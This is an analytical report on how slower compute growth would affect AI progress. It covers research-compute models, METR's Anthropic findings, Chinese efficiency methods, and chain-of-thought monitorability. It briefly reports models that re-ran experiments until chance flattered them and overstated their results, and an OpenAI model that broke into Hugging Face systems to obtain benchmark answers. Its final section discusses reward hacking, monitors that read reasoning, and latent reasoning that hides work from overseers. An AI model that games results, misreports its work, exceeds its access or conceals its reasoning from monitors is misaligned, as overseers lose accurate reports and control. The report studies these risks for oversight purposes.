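Whitfill and colleagues consider how fast a developer's total research compute grows, while Barnett considers how much a single project needs. A developer can be short of compute even if each project needs little, because it has thousands of projects to try and most of them fail. OpenAI evidently values the extra trials, since final training runs take only a small share of its research compute.

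The 2.5-fold yearly rise in Barnett's data also fits the second equation quite well. If ideas get harder to find, researchers need ever larger experiments to keep progress steady.

Unlike a cap, a slowdown in growth would also leave existing computing capacity in place. The largest data centre of May 2026 could have run about 760 of Barnett's median projects for 2028 at once. With slower growth, a developer would make fewer attempts than it otherwise would have, but few individual ideas would need more compute than was available.

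The two studies conflict about what would happen if experiment compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation, progress in methods would gradually fade towards zero. Barnett's catalogue suggests that researchers would still find plenty to do with small experiments. The evidence on past efficiency gains favours an outcome between these two for the first years of a stall. After that, Whitfill and colleagues seem more likely to be right, since the ideas that need little compute to test would run out first.

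### When AI does the research

Research also takes people, and Whitfill and colleagues add them in an appendix:

> yearly growth rate of methods ∝ (experiment compute^(1−α) × labour^α)^λ ÷ (methods)^β

For OpenAI, they use estimates of about 0.67 for α, which makes labour the more important input, and about 0.95 for λ ÷ β. These values hardly change their result. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

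AI labour could change it completely, because better methods produce more of it. When methods improve, the same chips can run more copies of an AI researcher, and each copy may also be more capable. This is how a software intelligence explosion would work. Suppose compute stands still and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research labour by 2^s. Progress then accelerates by itself if the added labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

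> α × λ × s > β

With the estimates above, s has to exceed 1.57, which means each doubling of efficiency would have to nearly triple research labour. Running twice as many copies would only double it, so each copy would also have to become about 50% more productive. This is demanding but not absurd. If α were 0.5, labour would have to grow more than fourfold with each doubling of efficiency.

The usual objection is that AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. The equation above probably exaggerates how far labour can replace experiments, since it implies that a thousand times more labour with no extra chips would multiply total research effort by about 100. If progress is instead limited by whichever input grows more slowly, a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would mostly wait for results. They would also run on chips that their experiments need. When Forethought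 questioned this objection in 2025, nobody had yet seen AI labour grow much faster than compute.

### Evidence from Anthropic

That may now have happened. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

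Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

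*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. This matters for hardware slowdowns because if chips were the only thing limiting research, extra AI labour would have achieved nothing. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the result rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute is a bottleneck, although he thinks a compute shortage could still begin to limit progress later. He adds that the result doesn't establish how much progress depends on scale-dependent innovations.

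Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of overall progress without faster compute growth. Methods are only one of the two factors in effective compute, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour needed rises with the square of that speedup, to four to nine times as much. Faster research also makes ideas harder to find sooner, which brings her estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

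Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would buy them more experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both grew in the same proportion, labour would account for 55% of their joint effect, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, and concludes that limits on research compute would work better than METR's figures suggest.

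Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about whether Anthropic's experiment compute also began to grow faster. METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's premise is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fast. But even on Tadepalli's figures, AI labour contributed a good deal, so the assumption that only chips matter looks wrong.

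### Epoch's test of AI working alone

At Anthropic, AI systems speed up human researchers. A software intelligence explosion would presumably need AI systems to do research with much less human help. Epoch AI tested whether they can by asking two models to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently solved this problem in a paper the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

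OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, apparently by adapting techniques it had already learned. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance made their results look better, and both overstated the results in their write-ups. Newer models that had already learned the human method still failed to match it.

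The models lacked research judgement and wasted some of their compute. A lack of chips doesn't seem to have been the problem. If the GPUs were H100s running at a third of their top speed, 3,000 GPU-hours would come to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 90 times what the Transformer paper used. Such waste would matter more during a shortage, and human researchers would still have to check every result.

This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. But the result and METR's finding that models design poor evaluations together suggest that human judgement is still a bottleneck alongside chips.

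### One slowdown, three outcomes

The equations can show how much the delay depends on who does the research. Suppose training, experiment and inference compute all grow fourfold a year, and then growth falls to twofold. The milestone is a hundredfold increase in the time horizon, for example from 16 hours to 1,600 hours (nearly ten months of work). The calculation uses the estimates above for γ, α and λ ÷ β, and assumes that progress in methods adjusts to the slowdown immediately.

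| Illustrative case | Time horizon, per year, before the slowdown | After it | Years to the milestone without a slowdown | With it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only experiment compute improves methods | ×3.4 | ×1.8 | 3¾ | 7½ | 3¾ years |
| AI does the research, and its labour grows in step with effective compute | ×9.7 | ×3.1 | 2 | 4 | 2 years |
| The same, but extra AI labour fully makes up for the missing chips | ×9.7 | ×7.1 | 2 | 2⅓ | 4 months |

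The first case reproduces the old seven-month doubling time almost exactly, which is some evidence that the numbers are consistent. Progress in methods would take months or longer to slow, so the real delays would be somewhat shorter.

In the second case, AI labour speeds up progress, but halving the growth of compute still halves its speed. AI researchers run on chips, so slower growth in chips means fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. This holds as long as the feedback stays below the threshold for an explosion, as it does in this example, where s is 1 and the threshold is 1.57. The slowdown delays progress by two years, compared with nearly four without AI labour.

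The third case is close to what people fear from a software intelligence explosion, and the delay would shrink further if progress also accelerated by itself. No evidence so far shows AI labour replacing chips to that extent. Anthropic had plenty of compute while it sped up, and the models in Epoch's test had more compute than they could use well, so neither example shows how far AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

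The present situation is probably between the first two cases and moving towards the second. A given slowdown would then delay progress more if it came before AI takes over most of the research than if it came afterwards. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion. Halving compute growth at that point would roughly cancel the low end of that speed-up, leaving AI progress about as fast as before.

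## Developers already short of chips: what have they done?

Developers short of chips have found ways to train and run their models with less compute, and have rationed access when that was not enough. With perhaps a tenth of the compute of their American rivals, Chinese companies have mostly stayed four to nine months behind the frontier. American companies that ran short in 2026 restricted their customers' use of AI. There is less evidence on whether scarcity made developers less careful, and most of it has other explanations.

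### How short Chinese developers are

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that frontier companies have about ten times as much compute as Chinese developers, who are under American export controls. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Chinese companies have partly made up for their chip shortage by renting chips abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. At home, the leading chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

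The shortage worsened in November 2026. New American rules bar data centres in other countries from providing Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence. Nvidia has also stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent expects delays in training its next models.

Chinese developers' compute has kept growing, but more slowly. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. By that rule, DeepSeek's main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, released in December 2024, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, previewed in April 2026. That is a threefold rise in 16 months, or a little over twofold a year, while the largest training runs worldwide have grown about fivefold a year. DeepSeek's training compute has therefore already been growing at roughly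 the rate that the whole industry may face around 2030.

### How DeepSeek economised

DeepSeek is the best-documented case because it publishes detailed accounts of its methods. One of its main ways to save computation is mixture of experts, in which the model sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion. Running every parameter would take 18 times as much arithmetic in V3 and 33 times as much in V4-Pro. The real saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would perform better.

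Developers also targeted attention, the step in which a model uses earlier text. An ordinary Transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also keeps a record of every earlier token, called the key-value cache, in memory. The computation and memory required are a serious problem for reasoning models, which write at length before answering.

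V3 reduced the cache with latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's record. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), this makes attention take three to four times as much arithmetic when the model generates text. The method is still worthwhile because chips generating text usually spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating.

DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in its next main version, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). A small component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token for its relevance to the new one, and the full attention step uses only the tokens with the highest scores. If it uses k tokens each time, a text of n tokens needs about n × k comparisons. For a million tokens and an illustrative k of 2,000, that is 2 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. The indexer still has to scan every earlier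 token, but this takes less computation than full attention.

V4 combines compression with selection. Some layers merge each short run of tokens into one entry, and the indexer selects which entries to read. Other layers merge much longer runs and read all the resulting entries. Both kinds also use the most recent tokens uncompressed. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. The figures for the smaller V4-Flash are 10% and 7%.

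DeepSeek also uses numbers with fewer bits. It trained V3 with 8-bit arithmetic, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, and V4 stores its experts as 4-bit numbers. So far the 4-bit format saves memory but not calculation time, because today's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek calculates that future chips could multiply 4-bit numbers by 8-bit ones a third more efficiently.

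The influence of export controls is probably clearest in how DeepSeek handles communication between chips. It trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia made for China by slowing the H100's links to comply with the original rules. In V4, DeepSeek divides the model's experts into waves, so that chips can calculate with one wave while they exchange data for the next. This makes ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and DeepSeek has tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

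These savings made V3 cheap to train. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost at $5.6 million, for 2,048 H800 chips over 55 days, but that covers only the final training run, not the experiments.

### Learning from other models

Chinese developers also save compute through distillation. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

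A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Those smaller models were less capable than R1, which scored 71.5% on a set of hard science questions. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

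Epoch AI's rough judgement is that distillation lets a developer match a model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

### Chinese-made chips

DeepSeek has been moving to Huawei's Ascend chips, starting with inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek released the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the chips.

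Training on Chinese chips has been harder. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend chips to post-train (refine after base training) DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training in general. The real test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training V5, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

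Supply is another problem. In April, Baptista reported for Reuters that DeepSeek was limiting its V4-Pro service and charging up to 12 times as much for it as for Flash, because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered enough Ascend 950 systems later in the year.

### How far behind they are

Epoch AI finds that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a range of four to 14. Most of the leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek judged V4-Pro to be three to six months behind on reasoning tests.

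A four-month lag may be a larger gap than it sounds. The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The frontier advances in jumps, so a follower can match a recent model and still be far below the newest one.

Researchers disagree about which way the gap is moving. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models caught up with the first leading model about twice as fast as in the era before. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first leading reasoning model and 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which opened the era of AI agents. By August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier, Kan and colleagues chose,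 although they still preferred Fable for their own work.

In June, however, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) puts it at about six months in November. Ahmed warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that it may reach nine months. *Average-Case Lower Bounds* notes that the gap began to widen when open-weight developers switched to sparse attention. Sparse attention skips most of the text, which could well make a model less capable, but the timing is weak evidence of this because American companies were adding compute very quickly in the same months.

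### Did scarcity cause the inventions?

Fortune (2026) describes the popular view that export controls forced Chinese developers to become efficient. It quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that top researchers with limited compute "also come up with extremely smart algorithms". Huang had a commercial interest in this argument because he was lobbying to keep selling chips to China.

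Epoch AI notes that a company short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. A company with enormous training runs loses more when an untested method fails, so it may stick to methods it knows.

But researchers with plenty of chips produced many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models. Companies with more chips can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. It thinks that, if anything, companies with more compute probably find new methods faster.

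The origins of DeepSeek's methods support this. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, five years before the export controls. The V4 paper credits Google's Noam Shazeer for a way of sharing memory within attention, Meta researchers for training a model to predict several tokens at once, and OpenAI for an adjustment to attention scores. DeepSeek developed latent attention and the lightning indexer itself, but American companies can copy them from its papers. Those companies may also have developed similar methods without publishing them, since they keep most of their designs secret.

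Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how efficient the resulting models are.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
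| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Four months after GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within four points of its score using about a sixteenth of the compute, though Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 as speculative. Part of that efficiency is the usual advantage of releasing later. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b make a fairer comparison because they came out within two weeks of each other and used almost the same compute. Qwen3-235B scored five points higher, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is only slight evidence that the Chinese company was more efficient.

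Scarcity probably changed what Chinese researchers worked on more than how inventive they were. They had strong reasons to save memory and get around slow links, and they did both well. Stein-Perlman expected roughly this when he doubted that limiting training runs would speed up algorithmic progress.

### The American shortage of 2026

American companies had far more chips than their Chinese rivals and were adding them more quickly, but they still ran short because customer demand grew even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If both rates held, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow about 2.9-fold a year.

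Whether chips are already short depends on the length of the requests. Epoch estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell systems sold by the end of 2025 could have run a large open-weight model at 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long coding sessions. It estimates potential demand from software engineers at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. At the top of that range, the systems could have met only an eighth of demand if the requests were long. If the requests were short, capacity would have been five times demand, a margin that would last about 18 months.

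The demand figures are rough because they come from indirect evidence, such as the number of tokens Google processes and the AI budgets of Apple's engineers. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. Smaller models also keep improving, so companies can serve the same needs with less compute.

Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in late March some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak times, and it stopped some outside tools from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding assistant surged, though the timing alone doesn't prove that compute was the reason.

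Companies also gave users less capable AI by default. Anthropic lowered a default setting for Claude's thinking and made a smaller model the default. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a model that answers quickly. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who studies AI compute, told Scientific American that companies preferred usage limits to higher prices so that everyone could keep using their products.

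Long inference also needs chips, which complicates the prediction that developers short of them would let models think for longer. A company with too few chips to serve its customers has a reason to cut long inference back. DeepSeek instead reduced the compute that long reasoning requires, and it reports that V4-Flash can match larger models on reasoning tasks when given more time to think. A slowdown might therefore reduce long inference at first and increase it later, once developers have made it more efficient.

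The documented cuts affected customers rather than research, which still takes most of the companies' compute. If companies keep protecting research, a moderate shortage will delay new capabilities less than it restricts the use of existing ones.

### Testing and the release of weights

Developers with fewer chips seem to test less before release and give less attention to misuse. That would be expected if scarcity makes developers less careful, but it is hard to attribute the difference to the chip shortage.

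Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or monitor its use, and others can train away the safeguards. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their best models only as a paid service and, at most, publish the weights of weaker ones such as gpt-oss and Gemma. But Epoch AI's records show that Alibaba, which faces the same export controls as DeepSeek, keeps some of its strongest Qwen models closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models despite having plenty of chips, then offered its 2026 model, Muse Spark, only as a service.

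Business strategy explains this pattern better. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. Cheap, downloadable models are a good way to win customers from a stronger rival. A chip shortage may add to the incentive to release open weights, because a company without enough chips to serve its users can let other companies run its model.

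There is little evidence on how these developers test for safety. The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* lists evaluations of writing, search, office work and coding, but no section on safety. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier DeepSeek model as leaving safety enforcement to its users. The leading American developers, by contrast, publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond to them. Factors other than money and chips also matter, though. Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in signing the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, which included a promise to publish such a framework.

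Cautious developers also take longer to release their models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Companies also use this time for work other than safety testing. But if Chinese developers released their models as soon as training finished, a four-month gap between releases would mean a gap of nearly eight months in development, and safety testing at the frontier would be making them look closer than they are.

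In a hardware slowdown, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters more than why developers release weights. A dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model could now be available for anyone to download four to nine months later, and a stall at the frontier would probably shorten that lag.

### What could mislead the comparison

Throughout their chip shortage, Chinese developers have had better-equipped companies to follow, which is the biggest difference between their position and a worldwide slowdown. They could copy published methods, train on American models' outputs, and learn from each new release what was possible. If every developer ran short at once, followers could still copy what existed, but nobody would be far ahead to show them the next step. The Chinese record is therefore good evidence about catching up with few chips, but not about advancing the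 frontier.

Their shortage was also less severe than the export rules alone would have made it, because they smuggled in some chips and rented others abroad. The United States caused only part of the shortage. Kok and colleagues report that Beijing has urged companies to use Chinese chips and held back approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The best-known developers are also the ones that survived, so their record leaves out companies that may have quit because they lacked chips.

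The American case has fewer of these problems, but the shortage has been brief and mild. Compute was still growing more than threefold a year, and the companies could deal with much of the shortage by giving customers less than they wanted. So this case can't show what they would cut if they had too little compute for research.

The November 2026 rules may provide a better test because they remove one source of compute suddenly, for reasons unrelated to how well Chinese developers were doing. If Chinese compute would otherwise have grown as fast as the compute used in DeepSeek's training runs, losing the 30% that comes from abroad would set it back about five months. If the lag grew by about as much during 2027, that would suggest that efficiency can't replace missing chips. If it barely changed, either efficiency or smuggling would have made up the difference.

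## Experiments on model reasoning: would scarcity make models harder to inspect?

Scarce chips alone would probably not make models harder to inspect. In 2026 models became much better at solving hard problems without writing out their reasoning, but this happened at companies with plenty of compute, while compute was growing fast. A slowdown might even keep reasoning readable for longer, if developers made up for weaker models by letting them write out more of it. The risk is that some developers would turn to latent reasoning instead.

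### Buying accuracy with inference

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it try a problem many times or reason for longer. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check its answers. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

> 1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. The first tenfold increase in cost adds 55 percentage points, and no further increase can add more than 35. Without a way to check answers, the developer can take the most common one, but this helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

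The compute needed for longer reasoning grows in a similar way. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated in October 2025 that raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% typically takes about 100 times as much inference compute, though on some benchmarks scores level off earlier.

Ord also argued that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, the training behind reasoning models, comes from teaching the model to use longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. It improved their answers somewhat even when the length of reasoning was fixed, but in Ord's example a larger gain came from reasoning about 30 times as long. In OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised scores half as much as using 100 times more for inference. A developer would therefore need 10,000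 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the rest of training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. Ord concluded that further gains from compute would come mostly from inference.

The o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes, so the slopes are rough. AI progress also sped up over the following year, and it didn't depend only on longer reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, outperforms its predecessor while writing fewer reasoning tokens, according to the blog post *astra is hard to monitor*. Ord's account still seems right about the first reasoning models, but less so about later ones.

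### Would scarce chips favour long inference?

Inference-time scaling shifts compute from training to use, which might suit a developer that can't get enough chips for a bigger training run. But the developer then needs extra compute every time somebody uses the model.

Ord cites estimates by Jones (2021) and Epoch AI that 1,000 times more inference helps a model about as much as 100 times more training compute. Let T be the compute used to train a model, and U the compute for all its use at ordinary length. If the developer follows the Chinchilla recipe, a training run 100 times larger produces a model about ten times as big, which costs ten times as much to run. The total costs are then

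> larger training run: 100T + 10U
>
> longer inference: T + 1,000U

Longer inference saves compute only if ordinary use of the model takes less than a tenth of the compute used to train it. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that limit after 4.5 trillion tokens of ordinary use. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of demand, the world's software engineers would use that many in about six hours.

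Scarce chips therefore favour long inference for a few valuable problems, such as AI research, but not for everyday products. This fits the 2026 shortage, when companies limited customers' use of long reasoning and kept most of their compute for research. A developer that could not build a larger cluster at any price might also accept the higher running cost.

This substitution would mostly help overseers, because a model that depends on long written reasoning gives them more to read. But it would cause problems for laws based on training compute.

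### Why written reasoning helps overseers

*Monitorability* is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Overseers can read a model's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and they usually have another AI model do most of the reading.

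Written reasoning is informative partly because an ordinary Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers only once. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, added that written reasoning is also informative because models struggle to leave information out of it, even when told to.

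*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, on coding tasks. It found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than one that read only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o could do this for o3-mini, a more capable model, so the monitor doesn't have to be as strong as the model it watches.

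Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said they had relied heavily on the model's written reasoning to work out what happened.

Most outsiders can't read a model's reasoning in full. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how governments might oversee AI in use, found that OpenAI gives customers only summaries and that some of Anthropic's strongest models show no reasoning by default. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company had a safety reason for hiding the full text. It wanted to avoid any pressure to make the reasoning look good, since a model under such pressure might learn to leave out the parts people object to.

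*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several rival companies, warns that overseeing models by reading their chains of thought might not remain possible. It calls this kind of oversight imperfect but promising, and asks developers to consider how their design choices would affect it.

### How latent reasoning works

A written token chosen from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most log₂ 130,000 ≈ 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind that choice can contain thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model passes a state like this to its next step without turning it into a token. A model that could do this without limit could reason at any length and write only its answer.

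A milder version is the *looped* or recurrent-depth Transformer, which runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Its effective depth is

> layers used once + (number of loops × looped layers)

so it can perform more steps in sequence without having more parameters.

Looping saves memory but not computation. Eight loops take about twice as much computation per token as four, so a developer short of processing power would gain from the extra loops only if the model needed fewer tokens as a result. A developer short of memory has a better reason to try looping, and memory is currently scarce. The memory saving may be smaller than it looks, because each loop may need its own key-value cache.

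Fully latent reasoning also takes a lot of compute to train. When a model learns from existing text, the chips can work on every position in a passage at once, because the text already contains each next word. But if each latent state depends on the one before it, the chips have to calculate the states in order. A developer short of chips might save compute when running such a model but need more to train it.

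### An experiment with looped models

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Han Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether more looping makes written reasoning less informative. The researchers used two small models from the Chinese company ByteDance, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters. Both normally loop four times, and the researchers also ran them with six and eight loops. The larger model has 48 layers, so its effective depth rose from 192 layers at four loops to 384 at eight.

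The researchers used 865 questions in eight sets and ran each question four times. In five sets, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition that should affect the answer. Another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged this hint and relied on it. The researchers repeated the tests with prompts that told the model to conceal the hint's influence.

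A model sometimes gets the right answer without using the hint, so the scoring had to allow for this. The researchers first estimated the smallest share of correct answers that must be due to the hint:

> share due to hint = (accuracy with hint − accuracy without) ÷ accuracy with hint

They then divided the share of correct answers that the monitor flagged by this number, and capped the result at 100%. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, at least three quarters of its correct answers with the hint are due to the hint. If the monitor flags 45% of all those correct answers, the score is 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%.

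More looping lowered the score on three of the eight sets. These are the results for the smaller model when the prompt told it to conceal the hint:

| Question set | Monitorability, 4 loops | Monitorability, 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five sets changed little. Accuracy and the amount of text the models wrote stayed about the same on most tasks, so the extra loops saved no tokens. They roughly doubled the arithmetic per token, and on some tasks the written reasoning became less revealing.

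Han Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped models were generally harder to monitor. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in their training. All the models were far smaller than frontier models, and running the ByteDance models at eight loops, twice their normal setting, may have affected their behaviour in other ways. The experiment shows that looping can hide reasoning when a model has been told to hide it, but a model built to loop more might behave differently and might also use fewer tokens.

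### Does any frontier model use it?

No frontier developer has said that its models reason mainly in latent form. The closest known case is GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported that Astra used a new technique, recurrent depth, that improved its performance and may have made its thinking less transparent, but OpenAI disputed the report (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

Pachocki replied that OpenAI's current models, including Astra, had a computational depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra can't do long chains of reasoning internally and still has to write out much of its work on hard problems. This relieved several researchers who had reacted with alarm.

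OpenAI staff attribute Astra's lower monitorability to its greater intelligence rather than its architecture. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, greater ability does explain a large part of the fall, but the rest is too big to ignore. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design.

The 2025 joint paper asked developers to report on monitorability. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote that paper and that the European Union's code of practice now calls for developers to report this to regulators.

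### Which efficiency methods hide reasoning

Most methods that developers use to save compute leave written reasoning in place, because they reduce the compute needed to produce each token without changing whether the model has to write it.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Likely effect on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | Memory and calculation | Little or none |
| Mixture of experts | Calculation per token | Little or none |
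| Sparse attention and compressed caches | Memory and calculation on long texts | Makes long reasoning cheaper, so possibly more of it |
| Long inference from a weaker model | Training compute | More to read |
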